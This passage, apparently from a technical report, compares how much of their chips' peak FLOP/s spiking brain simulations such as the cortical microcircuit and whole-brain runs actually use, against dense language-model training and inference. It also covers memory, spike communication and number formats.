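| 5 | $4.8 \times 10^9$ | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| 10 | $8.7 \times 10^9$ | 0.32% | 0.04% |
| 20 | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.60% | 0.07% |

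Neither machine reaches 1% of its peak under any of these assumptions. The EPYC node's utilization is 0.32% at the base clock. It would be 0.19% if all the cores ran at their maximum of 3.35 billion cycles per second, because the node's peak would be higher.

The last column of the earlier table gives the peak FLOP/s that each kind of hardware would need to run the microcircuit in exactly real time, if speed were proportional to peak. The required peak ranges from 2.7 trillion to 32 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 12, for the same model and time step. That is about 300 to 3,700 times the FLOP/s calculated from the model's operation count. Because this ratio depends on the hardware, no fixed factor converts a spiking simulation's FLOP count into the peak FLOP/s of the machine needed to run it.

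Part of the difference comes from the number format. An EPYC core can do twice as many FLOPs per cycle in single precision as in double. With single-precision peaks for both, the EPYC node would need 5.5 trillion FLOP/s to run in real time and the RTX 4090 with GeNN would need 22 trillion. The difference is still fourfold, and the real one is probably larger, since NEST might run faster in single precision.

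The factor also varies within one type of hardware. NEST needed ten times as much peak FLOP/s for real-time simulation on the twelve Xeon nodes as on the EPYC node. The RTX 4090 has five times the peak of the Titan RTX but ran GeNN only 2.6 times as fast, so its utilization was about half as high. A brain-scale forecast based on the Titan RTX's utilization would have overestimated the 4090's speed by about a factor of two.

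### Evidence that the processors were waiting

The utilization figures depend on an assumed operation count, but other measurements also suggest that the arithmetic units were mostly idle.

Kurth and colleagues compared two ways of placing 64 threads on the EPYC node. One filled all the cores of a single processor, and the other spread the threads over both processors, giving each thread more cache. Misses made up 43% of cache accesses with the packed placement and 25% with the spread-out one. With the spread-out placement, the simulation slowed down suddenly at 33 threads, when two threads first had to share an outermost cache.

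Power use suggests the same. The node drew 390 watts above its idle level with 64 threads spread out, but only 330 watts with all 128 cores running, which Kurth and colleagues attribute to cores waiting longer for data. The full node still used the least energy for the whole run, because it finished sooner and so drew its 200 watts of idle power for less time.

The RTX 4090 seems to have been stalled for much of its running time by something other than memory bandwidth. At a real-time factor of 0.27, reading 6.7 gigabytes of synapse data per biological second uses about 25 gigabytes per second, or 2.4% of the card's bandwidth of roughly 1 terabyte per second. The ring buffers should fit in its 72-megabyte cache, so they should add little memory traffic. In the 2023 tests, the 4090 also ran the model faster than NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU with about 1.5 times the memory bandwidth, so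 bandwidth can't have been the deciding factor.

Delays between kernels probably account for more. Each time step took 27 microseconds on the 4090, and kernel launches may have taken 10 or more of those. Scattered memory accesses and uneven loads could explain much of the rest, though these measurements can't separate them. Based on its energy per event, the whole workstation drew only about 260 watts during the run, although the card alone is rated at 450.

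### Would a different workload do better?

The microcircuit may understate the utilization that spiking simulations can reach. It is small for a modern chip, its 0.1-millisecond time step leaves little work between synchronizations, and the researchers were trying to finish one simulation as fast as possible rather than get the most simulation out of each chip.

**Running the same network on less hardware raises utilization somewhat.** Utilization roughly doubled when NEST ran on three Xeon nodes instead of twelve, and it rose from 0.20% to 0.32% with one EPYC node instead of two. The Jetson has less than a twentieth of the V100's peak, so with the same network it has over 20 times as many neurons per unit of peak FLOP/s, but its utilization was only about 1.6 times as high.

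When Kurth and colleagues ran the network on increasing numbers of cores in one EPYC processor, filling them in order, the speed rose in proportion to the number of cores up to 32, then faster than that up to 64. A single core running the entire network therefore used no larger a share of its peak than each of the 64 cores did. Giving a core more neurons reduces the time it spends waiting for other cores, but also means less of its data fits in the cache.

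Larger models usually need several GPUs, which have to exchange spikes. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex on 32 V100s. Each GPU had about 1.7 times as many neurons as the microcircuit and 2.5 times as many synapses, but the real-time factor was 15, compared with 1.84 for GeNN's microcircuit on one V100. Assuming a 0.1-millisecond step and three spikes per neuron per second, utilization was about 0.007%, less than a quarter of the single V100's. Golosio and colleagues describe communication as the main bottleneck when simple neurons run on many nodes, but it may not explain all of the drop, because the two runs used different simulators.

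A program can fit a larger network on one GPU by regenerating synapses whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes a University of Sussex team using this method to run a macaque model with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses on a single Titan RTX. The simulation took 35% less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer. The method keeps the chip busier by replacing memory reads with arithmetic. That arithmetic isn't part of the neural model, so whether utilization rises depends on whether it counts as useful.

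**Longer time steps.** Lengthening the step from 0.1 to 1 millisecond would cut synchronizations, kernel launches and neuron updates to a tenth. With fewer neuron updates, the useful work would fall from $8.7 \times 10^9$ to $1.7 \times 10^9$ FLOPs per biological second, so even a tenfold speedup would only double utilization. The benchmark doesn't allow 1-millisecond steps anyway, because an early study of the microcircuit found that 0.1-millisecond steps are needed to reproduce its activity accurately.

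**Many runs at once.** A processor can work on one simulation while another waits. Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor*, ran 512 copies of NEST at once on a server with two of AMD's newer processors. They measured the share of instruction slots that completed useful instructions, and NEST's share was among the three highest in the SPEC suite. The highest was 34%, for an encryption program, while programs that saturated the memory fell to 1%.

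This shows that NEST can keep a processor fairly busy, but not that it can approach peak FLOP/s. The copies ran small networks, one with only 128 neurons, so they needed far less data than the microcircuit. The measurement also counts instructions that look up addresses as useful work. Programs need vector instructions to get near peak. Li and colleagues found that these made up only 1.81% of instructions in the group of SPEC programs that includes NEST, compared with 26.48% in MLPerf, a set of machine-learning tests. They don't give a separate figure for NEST.

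No published measurement covers many microcircuits running at once on one GPU, but memory bandwidth limits the possible throughput. If an RTX 4090 used all its bandwidth to read synapse data, it could simulate about 150 biological seconds per second. That is about 40 times its present throughput, but it would use only 1.6% of the card's peak FLOP/s. The real limit would be lower, because the card's 24 gigabytes of memory can hold only about eleven separately wired copies, and their ring buffers wouldn't all fit in the cache.

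Higher throughput would help a researcher try many parameter settings, but not study how a network learns over hours or days of biological time, since each moment depends on the one before. Senk and colleagues add that researchers often need the result of one simulation before deciding what to run next.

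## How fully do dense networks use the same chips?

Training a dense network uses roughly 20 to 40% of a chip's peak FLOP/s, far more than any of the spiking simulations. A language model writing an answer for a single user uses well under 1%, about the same as the best spiking simulations.

### Why large matrix products suit the hardware

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices gives $n^2$ outputs, and each output takes about $2n$ FLOPs, so the whole product takes $2n^3$. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which makes $3n^2$ numbers, or $6n^2$ bytes in a 16-bit format. The arithmetic intensity is

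$$\frac{2n^3}{6n^2} = \frac{n}{3} \ \text{FLOPs per byte}.$$

The arithmetic grows with the cube of $n$ and the data only with the square, so larger matrices have higher intensity. With 16-bit numbers, a Rubin GPU becomes compute-bound at an intensity of 208, which corresponds to an $n$ of about 625. At $n = 8{,}192$ the intensity is about 2,700, or 13 times that threshold.

This assumes that the chip reads each number from main memory only once, although the arithmetic uses it $n$ times. Programs come close by cutting the output into rectangular tiles and keeping the data for a tile on the chip while computing it. If the matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the chip fills the gaps with zeros and multiplies those too. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) measured this padding on two generations of NVIDIA chips. For well-aligned matrices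 with $n$ of at least 4,096, the padding added 2 to 3% to the operation count on average and 9% at most. For $n$ below 512, it could add more than 50%.

Even a perfectly efficient matrix product runs below the advertised peak, because the peak assumes the highest clock speed and the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. During a long 16-bit product on an H100, an NVIDIA accelerator from 2022, Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average clock speed of 1,352 MHz. The chip's matrix units can run at up to 1,830 MHz, so no program could have exceeded 74% of peak at that speed.

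### Utilization in training

AI developers measure the efficiency of training with model FLOP utilization (MFU):

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{FLOPs per token} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

A token is a word or a piece of one. FLOPs per token count only the operations the model itself requires. Some programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, and this repeated work doesn't count. MFU is therefore similar to the utilization figures for the cortical microcircuit, which also count only useful operations.

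Training takes about 6 FLOPs per weight for each token. Running the network forward takes a multiplication and an addition per weight. Running it backward takes two more FLOPs to work out how the weight should change, and another two to pass the error back to the previous layer.

The newest figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection describes training a language model on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs. For an older comparison, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives figures for Meta's largest model of that generation, a dense network with 405 billion weights. Pedersen and colleagues collected a broader sample of 608 training jobs that an internal research group ran in 2025. Meta published the Llama 3 figures in the last column below, and the others are calculated from the MFU and the peak that each source used.

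| Training | Chips | MFU | Useful trillion FLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | 473 |
| 608 jobs, 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% on average | 248 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 8,192 H100 | 43% | 430 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 38 to 41% | 380 to 400 |

Beam had a lower MFU than Llama 3, but each of its GB300s did about 10% more useful arithmetic than each of Llama 3's H100s. The GB300's 16-bit peak is 2.3 times the H100's, so a program that speeds up by less than that has lower utilization on the GB300. Beam is also a sparser kind of network, which is harder to run efficiently.

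The 21% is for steady running. Restarts after hardware failures brought the average over all completed steps down to 18%, because the program needed about half an hour after each restart to get back to 90% of its usual speed. Of the 21.9 days, 77% went into steps that Reflection kept. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak over the whole period. A separate estimate based on the 23.8 trillion training tokens and Beam's 23.4 billion active weights gives 13%.

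Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% and then 7.7% in later training on longer texts. Some of that drop is probably an accounting effect, because Reflection's FLOP count leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to those before it. The omitted part was about 2% of the FLOPs at first, but its share grows with the length of the text.

A FLOP count can be wrong even for networks built from ordinary matrix products. One of the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined had a reported MFU of 54%, apparently among the best in the fleet, but hardware counters gave 26%. The training software had counted FLOPs as if certain layers took in 2,048 numbers per token, when they took in 512, and the corrected MFU was 18%. The average for the 608 jobs may still be about right, since the counters gave almost the same figure (25.0%).

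Pedersen and colleagues cite 35 to 50% as the healthy range for utilization, but a review of NVIDIA's own clusters found that training averaged about 20%. Much of the lost time goes to moving data between chips and to small operations between the matrix multiplications. Ordinary mistakes can also lower utilization a lot. One team's utilization rose 2.5-fold when they removed a debugging option they had left on. Published results from well-tuned runs are therefore a better guide to what the hardware allows than to what a typical user gets.

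### Writing text one token at a time

A language model processes the user's prompt before it generates an answer. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the model can put them through each layer as one large matrix product. It can't do this with the answer, because each new token depends on the one before.

To generate each token for a single user, the chip reads every active weight and does only two FLOPs with it, as in a dense layer with a single input. This is an intensity of about 1 FLOP per byte. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports weights of 14.5 to 16.1 gigabytes for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A Rubin would need about 0.8 milliseconds to read 16 gigabytes, but only 4 microseconds to do the arithmetic. It could therefore generate at most 1,200 tokens per second, using 0.5% of its peak 16-bit throughput.

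Companies that serve these models raise the intensity by processing many users' next tokens in one batch. By the earlier dense-layer calculation, about 220 users would be enough to make a layer of that size compute-bound on a Rubin.

In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) measured several models on a single H100. Their hardware counters showed the main matrix products running at 92.0% of the chip's throughput during prompt processing and 7.9% while generating text for one to eight users. The 7.9% overstates the useful work, because the H100's matrix units work on blocks of 64 rows and one user's token fills only one row. The other 63 rows are zeros, which the counter includes as work. For one type of layer, Siavashi and colleagues estimate that useful operations came to 0.11% of peak.

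The recorded times can be used to calculate how fully whole models use the chips, assuming two FLOPs per weight for each token and a peak of 835 trillion FLOP/s. Time per token is the average over the batch.

| Model | Tokens of earlier text per user | Users | Time per token (milliseconds) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,190 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8,190 | 32 | 1.52 | 1.3% |
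| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 1 | 22.91 | 0.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,048 | 32 | 0.98 | 7.8% |

Counting attention would raise the figures for long texts by up to about half. With one user, both models would then be close to 0.32%, the best spiking result on AMD processors in the previous section. Dense models and spiking simulations leave the chips mostly idle for much the same reason. Each reads a large amount of data and does very little computation with it.

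Llama-3-8B gains less from batching than Qwen3-32B because of the longer text. For each user, the model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens and rereads them for every new one. At 8,190 tokens these results take up 1.07 gigabytes per user, so 32 users have 34 gigabytes of private data, which batching doesn't reduce, against 16 gigabytes of shared weights. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) shows that this limits arithmetic intensity however large the batch is. For the models it analyzes, with texts of more than about 200 tokens, the limit is too low for a layer's attention and weight reads to become compute-bound at any batch size.

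Dense networks don't necessarily use better chips more fully. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models a range of possible accelerators, finds that matrix units would be at most 1% utilized with small batches. Even with the largest batch that fit in memory, only a few cases became compute-bound.

### Sparsity in large blocks

Many recent language models, including Beam, are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many smaller networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. Beam has 501.3 billion weights but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token, so about 95% of the network is inactive, somewhat like a brain in which most neurons are silent.

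Hardware can handle this kind of sparsity because a whole expert is either on or off. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's training software does this. After the router assigns tokens to experts, the software groups the tokens by expert, sends each group to the chip that holds its expert, and multiplies it by that expert's weights in an ordinary dense matrix product. It then returns the results to their original order.

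The blocks are much larger than those in a spiking simulation. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model that Siavashi and colleagues also tested, each expert has about 4.7 million weights, or 9.4 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. A spike in the cortical microcircuit selects 3,880 synapses, which take up 27 kilobytes. One address lookup therefore locates nearly 350 times as much data for an expert as for a spike. The program also uses each of the expert's weights for all the tokens in the group, whereas it uses each synapse only once per spike.

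Sorting and sending the tokens still takes time, and the matrix products are smaller than in a dense model. NVIDIA measured that matrix products take about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token. Without careful optimization, sending tokens between chips can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Some experts also get more tokens than others, which leaves some chips idle, much as uneven spiking does.

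*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) isolates the effect of adding experts by training small models that differ in the number of experts. Average MFU fell from 35.7% with one expert, which is a dense network, to 22.0% with 32. The 32-expert models took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as matched dense ones. This gap is small compared with the differences of a hundredfold or more between dense training and spiking simulation, and enough tuning may shrink it further. NVIDIA reports 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GB200 GPU for DeepSeek-V3, or 42% of that chip's 16-bit peak, although NVIDIA's software can also use shorter formats with higher peaks.

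The penalty is large enough to affect comparisons between networks. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) follows several mixture-of-experts models through training and plots their progress against FLOPs and against FLOPs divided by MFU, which is proportional to the GPU time each model used. The models rank differently in the two plots.

Mixture-of-experts models also need larger batches than dense models when generating text. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts, so with 32 users generating one token each, an expert processes an average of two tokens per layer, whereas a dense model would apply every weight to all 32.

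### Could emulations share a batch?

If batching can raise a language model's utilization from 0.3% to 8%, it might do the same for brain emulations. If someone ran many copies of one emulation, with the same synapses but different experiences, the program could read each synapse once and use it for every copy.

Two studies have tried this with spiking networks, with very different results. Saunders, Sigrist and colleagues (2019), in *Minibatch Processing in Spiking Neural Networks*, stored separate voltages for each copy of the network but shared one set of weights among the copies. Batching cut the running time about 880-fold in one test and 24-fold in another. But the networks were small ones for recognizing handwritten digits, and the simulator multiplied full matrices at every step, as a dense network does. One network had hidden layers of only 256 and 128 neurons, so a single copy left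 most of the GPU unused.

Schmitt, Rostami and Nawrot (2023), in *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks*, batched a network of 25,000 neurons that was much more like the cortical microcircuit. The GPU simulator GeNN handled its spikes as events. Running 40 copies together gave a speedup of only 1.6×, even though all the copies had identical wiring.

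A calculation for the microcircuit suggests that sharing gains so little because the copies rarely need the same synapses at the same time. The program reads a neuron's synapses only when that neuron fires, and in any one step it fires in about one copy out of 3,125. With 40 copies, sharing therefore saves less than 1% of the reads. If the copies fire independently, it takes about 5,000 of them for each read to serve two copies on average. In a language model, two users are enough for each read to serve two, because every user needs every weight of a dense layer.

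With 5,000 copies, the ring buffers would take up 95 gigabytes, because each copy needs its own 19 megabytes. That fits in a Rubin's main memory but not in its cache, so nearly every synaptic event would read and write a 64-byte cache line to save half the traffic for a 7-byte synapse. Each copy also has its own neuron voltages and currents. With the traffic for these and the ring buffers included, the roofline limit for the whole batch is about 1% of a Rubin's 32-bit peak. That is a higher share than the published simulations reach, mainly because the chip could work on one copy while another waits.

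Multiplying full matrices, as Saunders and colleagues did, would use much more of the chip's capacity. But the microcircuit would need a separate matrix for each of the 60 possible delays, which brings the total to $7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs per biological second. At its full 16-bit peak, a Rubin would simulate about 0.6 biological seconds per second of real time, summed over all the copies. A single RTX 4090 running GeNN simulates 3.7 with one copy.

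This assumes that the copies' synapses stay the same. A language model can serve thousands of users from one set of weights because a conversation doesn't change the weights. Emulations that learn would soon have different synaptic strengths, and the program would have to store and read each copy's strengths separately. The copies could still share the wiring (which neurons each neuron connects to, and with what delay) as long as no synapses formed or disappeared.

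Saunders and colleagues allow learning in a batch, but by default they average the changes from all the copies and apply the average to the shared weights. Developers train dense networks in much the same way. Averaging suits a developer who wants one network that has learned from many examples, but if the copies were meant to be separate emulated individuals, each would acquire a blend of everyone's experience.

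Some synapse models prevent copies of an emulation from sharing synapse strengths even earlier. In the more complex model of the 2025 emulation estimate, a synapse's strength depends on the recent spikes in that copy, so each copy needs its own value for every synapse.

### Number formats and the peak in the denominator

The precision of a number format depends on how many bits are in its fraction, the part that holds a number's digits. The usual 64-bit format has 52 and the 32-bit format has 23. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has only 7, so neighboring numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8%. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length, which is one reason chips have higher peak speeds in shorter formats.

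The steep rise in advertised peaks also comes from the matrix units. Pedersen and colleagues note that an H100's matrix units can do 16 times as many 16-bit FLOPs per clock cycle as its ordinary units can do 32-bit FLOPs. The table gives the peaks for one Rubin GPU in trillions of FLOP/s. Most of the figures come from NVIDIA's product page, but the 64-bit and 32-bit figures for matrix products come from a longer version of NVIDIA's table that the technology site Wccftech reproduced.

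| Format | Ordinary arithmetic | Matrix products |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 33 | 200 |
| 32-bit | 130 | 400 |
| TF32 (32-bit numbers with the fraction cut to 10 bits) | – | 2,000 |
| 16-bit | – | 4,000 |
| 8-bit | – | 17,500 |
| 4-bit | – | 35,000 |

(A dash means the table has no separate figure.) The 4-bit peak for matrix products is more than 1,000 times the 64-bit peak for ordinary arithmetic. Large matrix products do run faster in shorter formats, though not quite in proportion to the peaks. On a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured speedups over TF32 of 1.78 with 16-bit numbers, 3.27 with 8-bit and 6.10 with 4-bit, compared with 2, 4 and 8 based on the peaks.

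Spiking simulators get little of this, since they mostly use 64-bit or 32-bit numbers and can't deliver spikes with matrix units. Short formats can also change the results, because a simulation repeats very small updates thousands of times. If a program stores a neuron's voltage in BF16, the possible values between 8 and 16 millivolts above rest are 0.06 millivolts apart, so rounding removes any change of less than 0.03 millivolts. A spike in the microcircuit raises the voltage by 0.15 millivolts over about 16 steps, and most of those small increases would be lost if the spike arrived alone.

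Careful rounding can reduce the error from 16-bit arithmetic. Aizaz and colleagues compared 16-bit fixed-point neurons with a 64-bit reference. When they always rounded toward zero, slowly fading quantities reached zero too early and the voltage drifted. When they rounded up or down at random, with odds that depended on the remainder, the voltage error fell by about two-thirds. So 16 bits may be enough for some spiking networks.

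The choice of format can also make a dense network's utilization look better than it is. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports an MFU of about 60% for a language model trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic on H100s, but measures it against the 16-bit peak. If every operation had used 8 bits, the MFU would be about 30% of the 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) also uses the 16-bit peak for 4-bit training, and notes that the result measures effective speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. When one of NVIDIA's training runs switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit only, its MFU rose although its speed hardly changed, because it was then measured against a lower peak.

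For memory-bound work, a number format with fewer bits can raise speed while lowering utilization. Generating a token with 4-bit weights requires reading a quarter as many bytes as with 16-bit weights, so a Rubin could generate text up to four times as fast for one user. It would then use 0.2% of its 4-bit peak, compared with 0.5% of its 16-bit peak when using 16-bit weights.

The utilization figures for spiking simulation on GPUs are fractions of the chip's peak rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while those for training dense networks are mostly fractions of its peak rate for 16-bit matrix products. The 16-bit matrix peak is about 8 times the 32-bit peak on a V100 and 31 times on a Rubin. Dividing the training utilization by the simulation utilization omits this factor, so it understates how much more useful arithmetic the same chip does when it trains a dense network.

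## What changes when the simulation reaches the size of a brain?

The cortical microcircuit fits on one GPU. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons, and its synapses need far more memory than any chip has. The size of a brain-scale machine therefore depends mainly on how much data its chips can hold and how quickly they can exchange spikes.

### How many chips does it take to hold the synapses?

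Schöfmann and colleagues store 7 bytes for each synapse: 4 for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the number that identifies the target neuron. The table, calculated for this report, applies that figure to the usual range of synapse counts for a human brain and assumes 288 gigabytes of memory per Rubin GPU.

| Synapses | Memory (petabytes) | Accelerators with 80 GB | Rubin GPUs | Combined 32-bit peak of the Rubins (FLOP/s) |
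|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 0.7 | 8,750 | 2,400 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| $10^{15}$ | 7 | 87,500 | 24,000 | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |

Carlsmith's median estimate for the whole brain is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Eight Rubins have that peak throughput with 32-bit numbers, and a quarter of one Rubin has it with 16-bit numbers. But a machine with enough memory to store the synapses would have a peak throughput 300 to 3,000 times Carlsmith's estimate with 32-bit numbers, and 10,000 to 100,000 times the estimate with 16-bit numbers.

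Neuroscientists ran into this limit years ago. *Ready for Exascale*, a press release from the German research alliance JARA, reports that the simulator NEST has been able to handle about 1% of the human brain's neurons since 2014, but only by filling the entire main memory of petascale supercomputers such as Japan's K computer. Petascale computers can perform at least $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so they met Carlsmith's median estimate for a whole brain but ran out of memory at about 1% of its neurons.

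Seven bytes per synapse is probably too low for a simulation of this size. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 target neurons, but each Rubin would hold millions. Simulators also need memory for the neurons, the ring buffers and the tables that route spikes. Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, which is about 25 bytes per synapse. At that rate, a human brain would need 8,700 to 87,000 Rubins.

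Memory bandwidth matters less at this scale if the program reads a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A Rubin can read its whole memory about 67 times per second, while Carlsmith's firing rates require reading each synapse at most once per second. Even if every event moved a whole cache line in each direction, the traffic would use less than a third of the bandwidth. But a program that updates every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step has to read all of them 10,000 times per second. Doing that in real time for $10^{14}$ synapses would need the full bandwidth of 365,000 Rubins, 150 times as many as are needed to store the synapses.

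### Sending spikes between machines

When a neuron fires, its spike has to reach every chip that holds one of its targets. In the random network that Golosio and colleagues use for scaling tests, each neuron has an average of 11,250 targets, which can be on any GPU. With 1,024 GPUs, each GPU holds about 11 of them. If the network filled all 13,824 GPUs of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, each spike would have to reach about 7,700 GPUs, most of which would hold only one or two targets and so do only one or two additions.

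A real brain's connections are less scattered. Many are short, so a program can keep neighboring neurons on the same chip, but many others are long. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du et al., 2022) divides a model brain into voxels, the small blocks that make up an MRI scan. It sets the share of cortical connections that stay inside one voxel at about two-sevenths, based on brain imaging and anatomical data. Each cortical voxel has roughly 830,000 neurons, so most cortical connections in the model leave even a group that large.

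Golosio and colleagues cut the traffic by sending each spike only once to each GPU, however many targets the neuron has there. Each GPU keeps a table of proxies, which stand for neurons on other GPUs that have targets on this one. When a neuron fires, its GPU looks up which other GPUs hold a proxy for it and sends each one the proxy's position in that GPU's table. The receiving GPU then delivers the spike to the synapses listed under that proxy, as if it had come from a local neuron.

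These tables can themselves take up too much memory. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published simulation of individual neurons and synapses, which ran on China's LineShine supercomputer with 86 billion neurons spread over 294,912 processes. If each process kept a 4-byte table entry for every neuron, each table would take up 344 gigabytes, but sixteen processes share a computer with only 576 gigabytes of memory. Each process's table therefore lists only the neurons that have a target on that process. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, this cut total memory use by 35%.

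Simulators often exchange spikes with a collective operation, in which every process receives the spikes from all the others and discards those it doesn't need. This works poorly for a whole brain. If 86 billion neurons each fire once per second and each spike is sent as a 5-byte number identifying the neuron, a real-time simulation has to send 430 gigabytes per second to every computer. LineShine's computers can each receive about 200 gigabytes per second, and adding more computers doesn't reduce the amount each one must receive.

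Sending spikes only where they are needed produces many small messages, which use the network inefficiently. On average, each process in the LineShine simulation has about 19,000 others to send to, and a message is 357 bytes long. Feng and colleagues estimate that messages of this size would use only 4.4% of a link's bandwidth, because links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. In a real-time simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps, a process that sent a separate message to each of those 19,000 others would have about 5 nanoseconds per message.

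Feng and colleagues instead pass spikes along in stages. In their best arrangement, the processes form a three-dimensional grid, and each sends directly only to those in line with it along one of the three axes. In a roughly cubic grid, each process then has about 200 partners instead of 19,000. It combines all the spikes going the same way into one large packet, and a spike reaches any destination in at most three stages.

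Synaptic delays give the network time to do this. As in smaller simulations, the shortest delay sets how long processes can run without exchanging spikes. But signals take longer to travel between distant parts of the brain, so most spikes can wait much longer than the minimum. In the LineShine simulation, the shortest delay is one step and the average is 76, so a spike with an average delay that leaves at step 100 doesn't have to arrive until step 176. At each step, the program first sends the spikes that are due, then uses spare network capacity to send later ones early. The receiver holds these until they are due, so the simulated activity doesn't change.

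Together, these techniques made the program 59 to 262% faster than a version with collective exchange. Communication still limits how much a larger machine can speed up the simulation. For a model of half a brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 computers gave 93% of the ideal speedup. With 18,432 computers, this fell to 71%, because the communication took longer than the computation it ran alongside.

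### The largest simulations so far

The table shows two simulations with as many neurons as a human brain and a much more detailed simulation of a mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Level of detail | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs with 16 GB each | Integrate-and-fire neurons, no synaptic delays | 65 to 119 |
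| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 computers | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | At most 32 |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine computers | Integrate-and-fire neurons with synaptic delays | Not given |

The model by Lu and colleagues has far fewer synapses than a real brain. Its cortical neurons receive an average of 1,000 inputs each, and its cerebellar neurons only 100. Lu and colleagues say that bandwidth limits kept them from using more realistic numbers, which can be as high as 10,000. Multiplying the averages by the number of neurons in each region gives 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published total. The total may count each connection twice because each one acts through two types of receptor.

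The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, or 4.7 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses, and the neurons needed some of that memory too. Golosio and colleagues say this simulator doesn't store information about individual synapses.

Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times per second and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Synaptic events rose more than fourfold, but the running time less than doubled. A straight line through the two results suggests that about 49 of the 65 seconds did not depend on the number of spikes. That time presumably went to updating neurons and to fixed communication costs. The program used 1-millisecond steps, ten times longer than the standard for the microcircuit, so 0.1-millisecond steps could have made it several times slower.

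In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the mouse cortex that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. The website of Neulite, the simulator they built for it, describes the neurons as "perisomatic", meaning that their active ion channels are near the cell body. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that one simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to run.

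The simulation was large because of the detail in each neuron, and each of Fugaku's computers handled only about 62 neurons. Memory was not the constraint, since 26 billion synapses at 7 bytes each would fit on a single Rubin. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 quadrillion FLOP/s for the simulation. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) puts the whole machine at more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, so utilization was below about 2%, close to the 2% estimated earlier for detailed neurons on an Intel processor.

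Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that simulations at the scale of a monkey brain now seem technically within reach. He added that running such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

Feng and colleagues' brain simulation sustained 24.44 quadrillion FLOP/s on LineShine, which topped the supercomputer rankings in June 2026 (Ware, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest*). Each of LineShine's computers has a 64-bit peak of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, so utilization was about 1.1%. This is higher than the 0.03 to 0.3% calculated for the microcircuit, but the two aren't strictly comparable. The LineShine figure may include operations that the microcircuit count leaves out, such as generating random input.

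The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's computers to fit in memory. Together, those computers have 2.65 petabytes of memory, or about 27 bytes per synapse, close to the figure for Golosio and colleagues' GPUs. Their combined peak is $5.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, or 560 times Carlsmith's median. The model has only about 1,160 synapses per neuron, at the bottom of the usual range for the brain.

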